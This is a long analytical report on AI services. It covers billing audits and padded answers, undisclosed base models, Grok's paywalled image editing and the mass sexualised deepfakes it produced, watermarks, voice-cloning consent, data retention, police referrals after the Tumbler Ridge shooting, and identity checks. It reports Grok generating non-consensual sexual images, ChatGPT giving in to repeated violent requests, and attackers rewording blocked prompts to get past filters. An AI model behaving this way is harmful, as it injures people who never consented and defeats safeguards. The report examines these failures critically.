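The weakness is that the provider supplies the evidence. A block of text can be relevant to the answer even if the model never produced it while working on the question. An estimate of typical length doesn't show how long the model worked on a particular question. The researchers conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence the provider can't fabricate, from secure hardware, mathematical proofs or a third party that repeats the computation. IMMACULATE might help because its proof covers the number of steps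 the model took, but its designers argued this in theory and didn't test it.

A provider can also report the count truthfully but make the model write more than it needs to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues devised a simple check for such padding in visible answers. The auditor sends a question twice, asking for more detail the second time. The second answer is normally much longer, but it grows little if the provider is already padding. On four open-weight models, the check detected 85% of padding on average, with under 2% false alarms.

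When the researchers applied the check to 15 live services, seven appeared to pad their answers. The check can't reveal a provider's motive. They count any undisclosed instruction that lengthens answers as padding, even one that a provider added to improve them. Longer answers are sometimes worth the extra cost. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness helps it with hard problems, and the company's attempt to shorten the answers made the tool worse at coding.

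### Code tools built on another company's model

Customers of code tools may get the model they chose without knowing who made the model underneath it. Cursor, a code editor, offers its own model, Composer 2. According to reports in 2026, Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and did not name Kimi at launch.

If so, people who selected Composer 2 received Composer 2, so this wasn't model substitution. Building on another developer's model is a common and sensible way to save money. But a customer might want to know about the original model to look up its safety tests, or because their employer restricts models from certain countries.

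Lu and colleagues note that fingerprint tests tend to match an altered model to the one it came from, which makes them bad at catching a modified copy. The same tendency might help outsiders identify the original model when a company hasn't disclosed it, though it would be much easier if the company named the model in its launch announcement.

### What a provider could routinely supply

The easiest evidence for a provider to supply would be a label on every answer giving the exact model version, reasoning effort, numerical precision and system prompt version. The label wouldn't have to reveal the prompt's text. Together with a dated list of changes, it would have let a Claude Code user see on 16 April that the instructions had changed that day. A provider could falsify the label, but an auditor or a former employee could disprove such a specific claim.

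Labels don't reveal bugs, but a provider could help customers detect them by running a fixed set of tests on the version customers use and publishing the scores after each change. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the public version, but it hasn't promised to publish the scores. Publishing them would let customers compare their own experience with a much larger sample than any of them could collect.

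Providers could always list visible and hidden tokens separately on bills and let customers limit the hidden ones. Some APIs already offer such a limit. It caps how much a customer can lose to a wrong count, though it doesn't verify the count.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a hidden mark to the summaries of reasoning that customers already see. An independent auditor assigns each model a secret list of words, and the provider uses software that makes the model slightly favour those words in its summaries. The auditor can then count those words in a summary to check which model wrote it. However, a provider could still use the expensive model for the summary and a cheap one for the answer.

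These kinds of evidence would reveal different problems:

| Evidence | Changed settings | Bug | Different model | Inflated bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on each answer | Yes, if honest | No | Yes, if honest | No |
| Published test scores | If the effect is large enough | If the tests cover it | If quality falls | No |
| Separate token counts and a cap | No | Sometimes, if use jumps | No | Limits the loss |
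| Marked summaries | No | No | For the summary only | No |
| Proofs for a random sample | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes | In theory |

A label would be enough for most subscribers, who mainly want to know whether something changed on the day their results got worse. A hospital or bank that builds its own product on a model has more at stake and more bargaining power, and could require a list of permitted settings and a random sample of proofs in its contract. Smaller customers would benefit too if the provider ran the same system for everyone, because the provider couldn't tell which requests came from the auditor.

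## Should paying more loosen the rules for images and voices?

Labels and audits help customers who get less than they paid for, but they don't help a woman whose colleague pays an image service to undress her in a photo. The colleague gets the picture he wanted and the provider gets his money. The woman never agreed to any of this, and she can't avoid the harm by switching to a safer service because she isn't the customer.

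A fraudster can use a voice service to clone a man's voice, then call his mother and ask for bail money. This harms both the man and his mother, though neither has a contract with the company that provides the service. An image or voice service can therefore be unsafe even when buyer and seller are both satisfied with the price and terms.

### How Grok's image editing went behind a paywall

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in late 2025 also owned the social network X. At that time, anyone could tag Grok's public X account under a photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies to someone else's post.

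On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. It conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

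The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group didn't look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with people invented from text. The group's definition of sexualised images also included swimwear. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, which that definition may not support.

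On 8 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to send image requests to Grok's account. Everyone else got a refusal and a link to subscribe. But according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the limit covered only requests that tagged Grok in a post. The "edit image" button on photos stayed free, as did Grok's own app and website. The Washington Times (2026) found that the button still worked for free users a week later.

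On 14 January, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could now ask Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. In *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, Kapoor (2026) describes the rule as a response to the global backlash. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that people could still make sexual images privately in the app.

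### Does payment deter abusers?

The argument for restricting image generation to subscribers is that their card details can help the company or the police find out who made an image. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports several objections. Deepfake expert Henry Ajder said that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing helps only once the image exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had sexualised, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, a status that on X comes mainly with a paid subscription. She also said X removed her own verified status after she complained, without refunding her $8 monthly fee.

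The British prime minister's spokesperson said X had merely turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". Refuge, a charity for victims of domestic abuse, called it "the monetisation of abuse". Refuge accepted that the paywall might slightly reduce the number of images and make abusers easier to trace, but said this was little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction.

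Convictions matter because a card number is a weak deterrent unless somebody acts on it. In a hypothetical case where a subscription costs $8 a month and one abuser in 1,000 eventually pays a $5,000 penalty, the average abuser can expect to lose $5, which is less than one month's subscription.

The best evidence on the paywall's effect comes from AI Forensics. Verified users made 22% of Grok's images on X before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the end of December to under 10% by 13–14 January, but AI Forensics thinks new safeguards caused this drop.

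To see how much each change could have contributed, start with 1,000 images, of which 500 show minimal attire, and assume that subscribers behaved like everyone else:

- paywall alone: 220 images remain, and 110 show minimal attire
- safeguards alone: 1,000 images remain, and 100 show minimal attire
- both: 220 images remain, and 22 show minimal attire

The paywall may well have spared many people from abusive images. But the safeguards alone could have achieved about as much, without taking harmless image editing away from free users or leaving harmful editing available to subscribers. The calculation is rough, because some pictures of people in swimwear are innocent and nobody has published the share of abusive images that came from subscribers.

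In March xAI put Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, behind a subscription as well. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* reports that the company did this because its number of users had grown. Image generation is expensive, so a company has a reason to charge for it whether or not the charge protects anyone.

### What xAI and the authorities did later

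The problem outlasted the January rules. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Supporters of traceability want this kind of action, but the lawsuit came after he had made the images.

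Baltimore sued the company first, under the city's consumer protection law (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026), and Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November. Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards because they "saw a market opportunity for more profits" (quoted in The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). It also says people could still produce abusive images after the paywall was introduced (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026).

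The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that the offenders had broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, which it said it had since tightened (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). This is hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' finding that simple requests to Grok's account were enough in December. The company's statement may be truer of later cases, and the courts have not yet ruled.

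These lawsuits show that consumer law is an awkward fit for the problem. Much of the states' case is that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, but a Grok image can harm someone who never read X's promises. Oregon also claims that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice, which addresses the harm more directly.

Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated in October, says Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and has made no finding on them. The case excludes xAI because British law limits what Ofcom can do about images from a standalone chatbot, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026). The European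 Commission is also still investigating. Vergnolle notes that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok.

Two new laws are more direct, targeting the tool regardless of who pays for it. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) describes a state ban on services that let users make nudified images, in force since 1 August with fines of $500,000. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to suspend it. An EU ban took effect in early December.

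A group of attorneys general asked xAI how it would let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* from the D.C. Attorney General's Office. This proposal wouldn't protect people without an X account, but it would make consent depend on the person in the photo rather than the subscriber.

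### How an image carries a record of its origin

Blocking an abusive request is the best protection, but people also need a way to recognise the synthetic images that services produce. Providers use three methods for this, often together.

A visible mark is a logo or caption on the picture. People can see it without special software, but anyone can remove it by cropping out the corner or painting over it.

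Signed provenance data is a record attached to the file. The main standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft. The image generator records which tool made the picture, calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If a forger changes the picture, the code no longer matches, and if they change the record, the signature is no longer valid. But they can delete the record, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. OpenAI, which attaches such data to ChatGPT's images, has warned that most social networks strip it from uploads.

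An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself. Suppose the software makes each pixel one level brighter or darker, on a scale of 0 to 255, according to a secret list of plus and minus signs. To look for the mark, a detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by its sign in the list, and averages the results. An unmarked picture gives roughly 0 and a marked one roughly 1. If brightness typically varies by 40 levels across the picture, the error in that average for a picture of a million pixels is about:

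40 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.04

A score of 1 is 25 times the typical error, so a picture with that score almost certainly carries the mark. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its size doubles the error to 0.08, but the mark is still easy to detect if the detector can match the crop to the right part of the pattern. For a 100-by-100-pixel scrap, the error is 0.4, and about 1 in 160 unmarked scraps would score 1 or higher by chance, far too many for a service that checks millions of pictures.

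Google's SynthID uses one neural network to add a watermark to an image and another to detect it. Google trained them so that the watermark would survive cropping and compression. An attacker can try other methods, such as adding noise to the image and having another AI model redraw it, which has removed some watermarks in experiments.

| Mark | Cropping | Re-encoding, such as saving a smaller JPEG | Reposting on a social network |
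|---|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | Removes a logo near the edge | Usually leaves it readable | Usually leaves it in place |
| Signed provenance data | Breaks the match, unless the editing program signs a new record | Often deletes the record or breaks the match | Often strips the record |
| Invisible watermark | Usually leaves it detectable, unless little of the picture remains | Weakens it, but usually not fatally | Usually leaves it detectable |

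Failing to find one of these marks does not prove that a picture is real, because someone running an open-weight model can switch the watermark off, and one company's detector may not recognise another's mark.

### Clean pictures and private galleries

Google has sold removal of a visible mark as part of its most expensive plan. When it launched the image model Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, pictures from the Free and AI Pro plans carried a small sparkle in the corner. AI Ultra subscribers, who then paid $250 a month, got pictures without it. Google said that professionals needed a clean canvas. Developers using AI Studio also got pictures without the sparkle, at about 13 cents per standard picture. All the pictures still carried the SynthID watermark.

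OpenAI made a similar distinction when it launched its video generator Sora in December 2024. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan could download videos without the visible mark, but OpenAI still attached provenance data. This is weaker than Google's arrangement, because the data may disappear when someone uploads the video to a social network.

Midjourney instead charges more for privacy. It shows customers' pictures in a public gallery by default, and in 2025 only its Pro and Mega plans, at $60 and $120 a month, included Stealth Mode, which keeps pictures out of the gallery. Midjourney can still see those pictures, filter requests and investigate accounts. It has labelled images as AI-made in their metadata, but it had not announced an invisible watermark like SynthID. If someone strips the metadata from a private picture, an outsider may have no way to check where it came from.

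The professionals who buy these features usually have good reasons. An advertising agency can't deliver a poster with another company's logo in the corner. A designer working on an unreleased car can't put drafts in a public gallery, and neither can an author whose contract forbids showing the cover early. Forcing them to publish everything would do little for the public, since drafts kept inside the studio don't deceive anyone.

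The public has a stake once a realistic picture circulates. Even then, letting customers pay to remove a visible logo does the public little harm, because a dishonest person can simply crop it out. The option mainly saves honest customers some work. Removing the invisible mark would do more harm, because it is often the only mark left after several reposts. There is also no good commercial reason to sell its removal, since it doesn't spoil the look of a poster. AI Forensics notes that the EU's AI Act already requires machine-readable marks.

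A watermark can also preserve confidentiality, since it only needs to show that a certain company's AI made the picture, without naming the customer or the project. If the provider keeps a separate record linking the picture to an account, it can use that record only to investigate serious abuse. Journalists and dissidents would have reason to worry about a watermark that anyone could trace to a person.

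Private generation makes abuse harder for outsiders to detect. Outsiders could count Grok's images in January because the account posted them in public, which made the abuse far worse for the victims but also drew in researchers and regulators. Nobody outside the company could do the same count for images made privately in the app, where AI Forensics found much more explicit material in a sample of 2,000 conversations. If a provider sells privacy, its own checks have to be at least as strict for private images as for those in the public gallery, since fewer outsiders will notice when the checks fail.

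### Who agreed to the cloned voice?

Cloning a voice takes only a short recording, which a stranger can often find on social media. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to clone voices from public recordings using six voice-cloning services. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. They made the clone after the tester ticked a box confirming that they had the right to use the voice.

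Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers got round this by playing audio from a computer. Descript's check was better because it asked the speaker to read a specific consent statement, so an old interview or podcast couldn't be used. A fraudster could still have had another company's voice clone read the statement. Descript asked for only a name or an email address to open an account, so its relatively good check didn't depend on payment.

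ElevenLabs had stricter rules for its better voice clones. In 2025 its quick version was available from the $5 Starter plan and relied on the tick box. The professional version, which copied a voice more closely, required the $22 Creator plan and at least half an hour of audio. The customer also had to read a short text aloud so that software could compare it with the uploaded recordings. A tighter check on the more expensive version makes sense when that version can do more harm, but the looser check on the cheaper one was a weakness, since a quick clone may be good enough for a call on a bad phone line.

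ElevenLabs tried a paywall as a safety measure three years before X did. In January 2023, soon after its public launch, people used it to make celebrities' voices read out racist and violent texts. The company said that free, anonymous accounts had made almost all of the malicious recordings, and it moved cloning to paid plans. That is evidence for a paywall only if free accounts made a smaller share of all recordings than of malicious ones. If they made 95% of all recordings, they would also make 95% of the malicious ones even if paying customers misused the service just as often.

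That remedy proved limited a year later, when thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Audio analysts traced the voice to ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. A magician, Paul Carpenter, told NBC News that he had made the recording in under 20 minutes for $1 and that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him $150. The US Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million.

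Tracing partly worked here. ElevenLabs could find the account, but its records alone would not have revealed who had ordered the call, and the voters had already heard it. ElevenLabs also offered a public tool that estimated whether a recording came from its software. This helps a journalist checking a suspicious file much more than it helps someone answering a call.

Voice cloning has valuable uses that an overly strict rule would hinder. People who are losing their speech to illness can keep a version of their own voice, and an actor can license a clone for a game. A film studio may need audio without a spoken notice that it is synthetic. All of them can provide the speaker's consent. For someone who has already lost their voice, a service could accept old recordings along with confirmation from a relative or doctor, though this is slower than reading a sentence aloud.

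More expensive plans can reasonably include better sound, more hours, a clean picture or a private project, but they shouldn't let subscribers skip the consent check for the person whose face or voice is in the result, because a subscriber has no right to consent for someone else.

### What would show whether payment deters abuse?

A provider could begin by publishing how many of every 10,000 requests on each plan are abusive. It should count requests that its filters blocked as well as those that produced images or recordings. Researchers could then measure attempted abuse on each plan even if the provider had switched the harmful feature off. Reviewers would check a random sample of requests without knowing which plan each came from. If 1% of free requests and 0.5% of paid ones were abusive, a sample of about 4,700 from each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference.

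Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that traceability deters anyone. Abusers may be less willing to spend $8, or may not have a card. To test the effect of traceability, a provider could keep the price the same and ask a random half of new subscribers for a payment method that identifies them, while letting the others use prepaid cards. If the first group made fewer abusive requests, the provider should also check how many people in that group abandoned the purchase at the payment page, since the worst customers might have left there.

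X's most useful records cover the days around 8 January 2026. The company could report how many of the free accounts that had made abusive images went on to subscribe, how many stopped making them and how many switched to the "edit image" button. It could also report how often card details identified a real person, and how often that person was banned, sued or prosecuted. It should report figures from after 14 January separately, because the new safeguards then began to change what subscribers could make.

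Researchers can't tell from X's records who moved to another company's app, so they would also have to watch for a rise in abusive images elsewhere. If a paywall drives half of the abusers to a free rival with no safeguards, it protects far fewer people than researchers would estimate from the provider's own figures.

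## How much should a provider know about its customers?

A provider can trace who made an abusive image only if it keeps records, and those records also contain what honest customers have told it about their health, debts and marriages. A provider that stores and reads more will probably catch more misuse, but it will also have more private information that an employee could read, a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

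### What providers keep

How long a provider keeps chats, like whether it trains on them by default, depends mostly on the type of plan.

| Service | Does the provider train on chats? | How long does it normally keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT business plans | Only if the customer opts in | Qualifying organisations choose |
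| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days, or not at all for approved customers |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training data |
| Claude Team, Enterprise | Only if the customer opts in | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days, or not at all by agreement, though normally not for Fable or Mythos |
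| Gemini app (2025 rules) | Yes, while the activity setting is on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read them |
| Gemini API, paid (2025 rules) | No | Up to 55 days |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not stated in the notice on training |
| GitHub Copilot Business, Enterprise | No | Not stated in the notice on training |

In 2025, people could use the Gemini app with its activity setting turned off, in which case Google stored new chats for up to 72 hours. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) quotes a user who said the mobile app closed when they refused to share data for training. One complaint doesn't establish that Google had stopped letting people use the app with the setting off.

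Anthropic didn't normally train on consumer chats until 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow it. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If they agreed, Anthropic kept their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic said the data would improve its models and help its safety systems catch scams without flagging harmless chats. A single setting covered both purposes, so customers couldn't agree to help only with safety.

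Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but Anthropic can't remove it from a model it has already trained. Different rules apply if automated systems flag a chat as a breach of the usage policy. Anthropic may then keep the chat for two years and its safety scores for seven, according to its article *How long do you store my data?*. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for businesses. A mistaken flag can therefore reduce a customer's privacy as well as deny them an answer.

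GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, began training on data from individual Copilot plans on 24 April 2026. GitHub says it may use prompts, answers, file names and the code around the cursor, and may share them with Microsoft. It doesn't use code that is merely stored in a private repository, but it can use private code that Copilot processes while the programmer works. GitHub excludes repositories that belong to its enterprise customers, but employers still worry about staff who use personal plans at work. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026), for example, bars such plans for the university's own code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval.

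BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* points out that OpenAI's automated tools and human reviewers may still examine users' chats for safety after those users have opted out of training.

A court can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, the judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. The order covered Free, Plus and Pro customers but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or answers after processing them. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said this was because it had never held those customers' data.

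OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, although the company kept some of the chats it had already saved. Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, had no more protection from the preservation order than users on the Free plan. The court later required OpenAI to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million chats without the users' names.

### When a chat reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT conversation can be reported to the police. Automated systems flag the conversation, and trained staff read it along with the surrounding messages. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to specialists. If the specialists find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. If a teenager is in acute distress, it may instead alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's,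 without showing the parent the chat.

The police can also ask for data. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 146 requests for the content of chats in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that the company disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75 requests, but only one of ten emergency requests.

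Reports of child abuse go through a separate channel. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes them to the police. Several reports can concern the same user or image, so the total isn't a count of offenders.

#### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself.

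OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it. They considered telling the police but did not find "credible and imminent planning". She then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

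*Mass Murderer’s Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some OpenAI employees had wanted to warn the authorities. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has yet tested this allegation.

The chats became public on 8 December, after a judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed. They show that the user told ChatGPT in December 2024 that she wanted to carry out a shooting, and that by May 2025 she was using it to act out mass killings in fiction. Both came before the ban, though it isn't clear how much of this the reviewers read. ChatGPT often refused her requests at first, then complied when she repeated them. It also urged her more than 500 times to seek help. Several months before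 the attack she mentioned, possibly on the second account, that she owned semi-automatic rifles.

The police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and once temporarily taken away the family's guns. They didn't know about the chats, and there is no sign that OpenAI knew about the visits.

OpenAI has changed how it interprets its stated rule more than the rule itself. Gizmodo reported that in 2025 reviewers could already tell the police about an imminent threat to others. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a weapon and a time. She said OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June under the new criteria.

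### Should providers report more people?

The best argument for a lower reporting threshold is that the police can combine a report with what they already know. A violent story is more worrying when its author has guns at home and a history of crises, and the police may be the only ones who can check. Banning a user without reporting them can also make things worse, because the provider can no longer monitor them.

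The argument for a higher threshold is that very few people who write violent things attack anyone. Some are novelists, and others are angry, or frightened by their own thoughts. A visit from armed officers can endanger a person in a mental health crisis, and people who fear such a visit may stop telling anyone, including a chatbot that would have urged them to get help. We also can't be sure that a call to the police would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, since they already knew the family.

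It helps to look at how many extra reports each extra success would require. Suppose reviewers confirm 10,000 accounts a year with seriously violent content, and five of the users will go on to attack someone:

| Policy | Accounts reported | Future attackers among them | Extra reports per extra attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 2 | – |
| Middle | 1,000 | 4 | 400 |
| Report everyone | 10,000 | 5 | 9,000 |

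These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. In this example, a middle policy could be worthwhile even though reporting everyone would not be, depending on what the police do with the 400 extra reports. Checking each name against gun licences and earlier callouts would harm few people, while sending officers to 400 homes would harm more. A provider could justify a lower threshold for reporting where a specialist unit makes these checks first. It should be much more reluctant to report people in a country whose government punishes dissent.

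The Tumbler Ridge case can't show where the threshold belongs, because it involves a single account that preceded a massacre and doesn't include similar accounts that weren't followed by violence. A broader review would be more informative. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral, though it can do this only for chats it has kept. If OpenAI published how many more cases it would refer under its new criteria, and the police reported what they found, others could begin to fill in the table with real numbers.

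OpenAI has promised transparency about its reports to the police. Its transparency page counts government requests and reports of child abuse, but not the times the company warned the police about violence. OpenAI also refused to give British Columbia the chats in this case, and in October it went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

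### Proving who you are to get a stronger model

OpenAI might have recognised the second account if it had required every user to show identification. It doesn't, but both OpenAI and Anthropic ask people for identification if they want help with some kinds of dangerous work.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request. A programmer might send it to repair a product or a thief to break into one, and the provider can't tell which from the text alone. Under the Trusted Access scheme, individuals verify their identity and companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need an even more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only programme.

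Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is open to the public. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is only for customers Anthropic has vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic released the first version, Mythos Preview, to large companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase and about 40 other organisations, according to Fortune (2026). By June, about 200 groups had access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the new groups, which made it hard for outsiders to judge the selection.

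Starting with large technology companies was reasonable, because a flaw that Apple repairs no longer threatens anyone with an updated iPhone. It did less for a small hospital with a badly configured server of its own. Since October, such a hospital has been able to apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
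|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Studying malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Organisations on Enterprise or the API | Organisations on Enterprise or the API |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity, description of the work | Also security certificates, published work or test reports | Also authority to test such systems |
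| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

Individuals need a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their address and registration number as well, and must meet security rules that make a stolen login less useful.

The programme excludes everyone on the Free plan and anyone who can't or won't show identification. Independent researchers can't get more than Defense Access, however skilled they are. A new testing firm may also struggle to qualify, because a firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Companies can't yet use this access in products that let their customers prompt the model directly. These limits are defensible for the most dangerous work, since a criminal can register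 a company in an afternoon, but they are harder on honest newcomers, who may need the access to build the record Anthropic wants.

Identifying customers doesn't prove that they have good intentions, so Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data, apart from some organisations with an exemption, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Most verified customers therefore give up some privacy both by telling Anthropic who they are and by letting it keep what they write.

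### Guessing and checking age

Age rules affect many more people. ChatGPT estimates whether each user is under 18 and gives those it identifies as teenagers a more protected service, with less graphic content and no violent or romantic role-play. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* adds that teenagers currently see no adverts. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that the company treats users as minors when the estimate is uncertain, and that adults can verify their age to have the restrictions removed.

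That policy moves the errors from teenagers to adults. Neither document gives error rates, so take 1,000 imaginary users, of whom 900 are adults and 100 are teenagers:

- A system that recognises 90% of the teenagers and mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers restricts 90 teenagers and 45 adults. It misses ten teenagers.
- A more cautious system recognises 95% of the teenagers but restricts 15% of the adults. It misses only five teenagers, but it restricts 135 adults, more than the number of teenagers it protects.

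For most of those adults, the restriction is a nuisance. Someone writing a crime novel may have to choose between using the service for the book and protecting their privacy, because they must prove their age to lift the restriction. The estimate itself also intrudes on privacy, since OpenAI bases it partly on what people talk about and when they use the service.

Claude is for adults only. When this became news in September 2026, The AI Downside collected reactions from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One user said they would rather cancel and run an open-weight model than show identification. Another observed that Anthropic couldn't work out their name and address from their chats but would learn both from their ID. These few complaints come from unusually technical people, but the second point is sound. It applies most to free users, since many subscribers have already given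 a name with their payment card.

Stored identity documents are also a target for hackers. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs from a contractor that handled appeals about age. A provider could reduce this risk by using a separate company that checks the document, deletes it and tells the provider only that the customer is over 18. That is enough to enforce an age limit, though the provider may need the customer's name to stop a banned user from returning.

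### Monitoring without reading

For business customers, the dispute over privacy has centred on Anthropic's model Fable. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it required customers to let the company keep their prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even if they had a zero-retention contract for other models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker rewords a blocked question hundreds of times until one version gets through.

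*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined, because it didn't want to expose the secret questions in its AI test. According to AWS's documentation, customers who wanted Fable through Amazon's cloud service had to turn on a setting that let Amazon share their data with the model's developer.

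In August, OpenAI announced a competing approach. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep zero retention for eligible API customers, except for images that may show child abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to report. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software would look for patterns across a customer's requests. The requests would stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's systems encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal, not the text.

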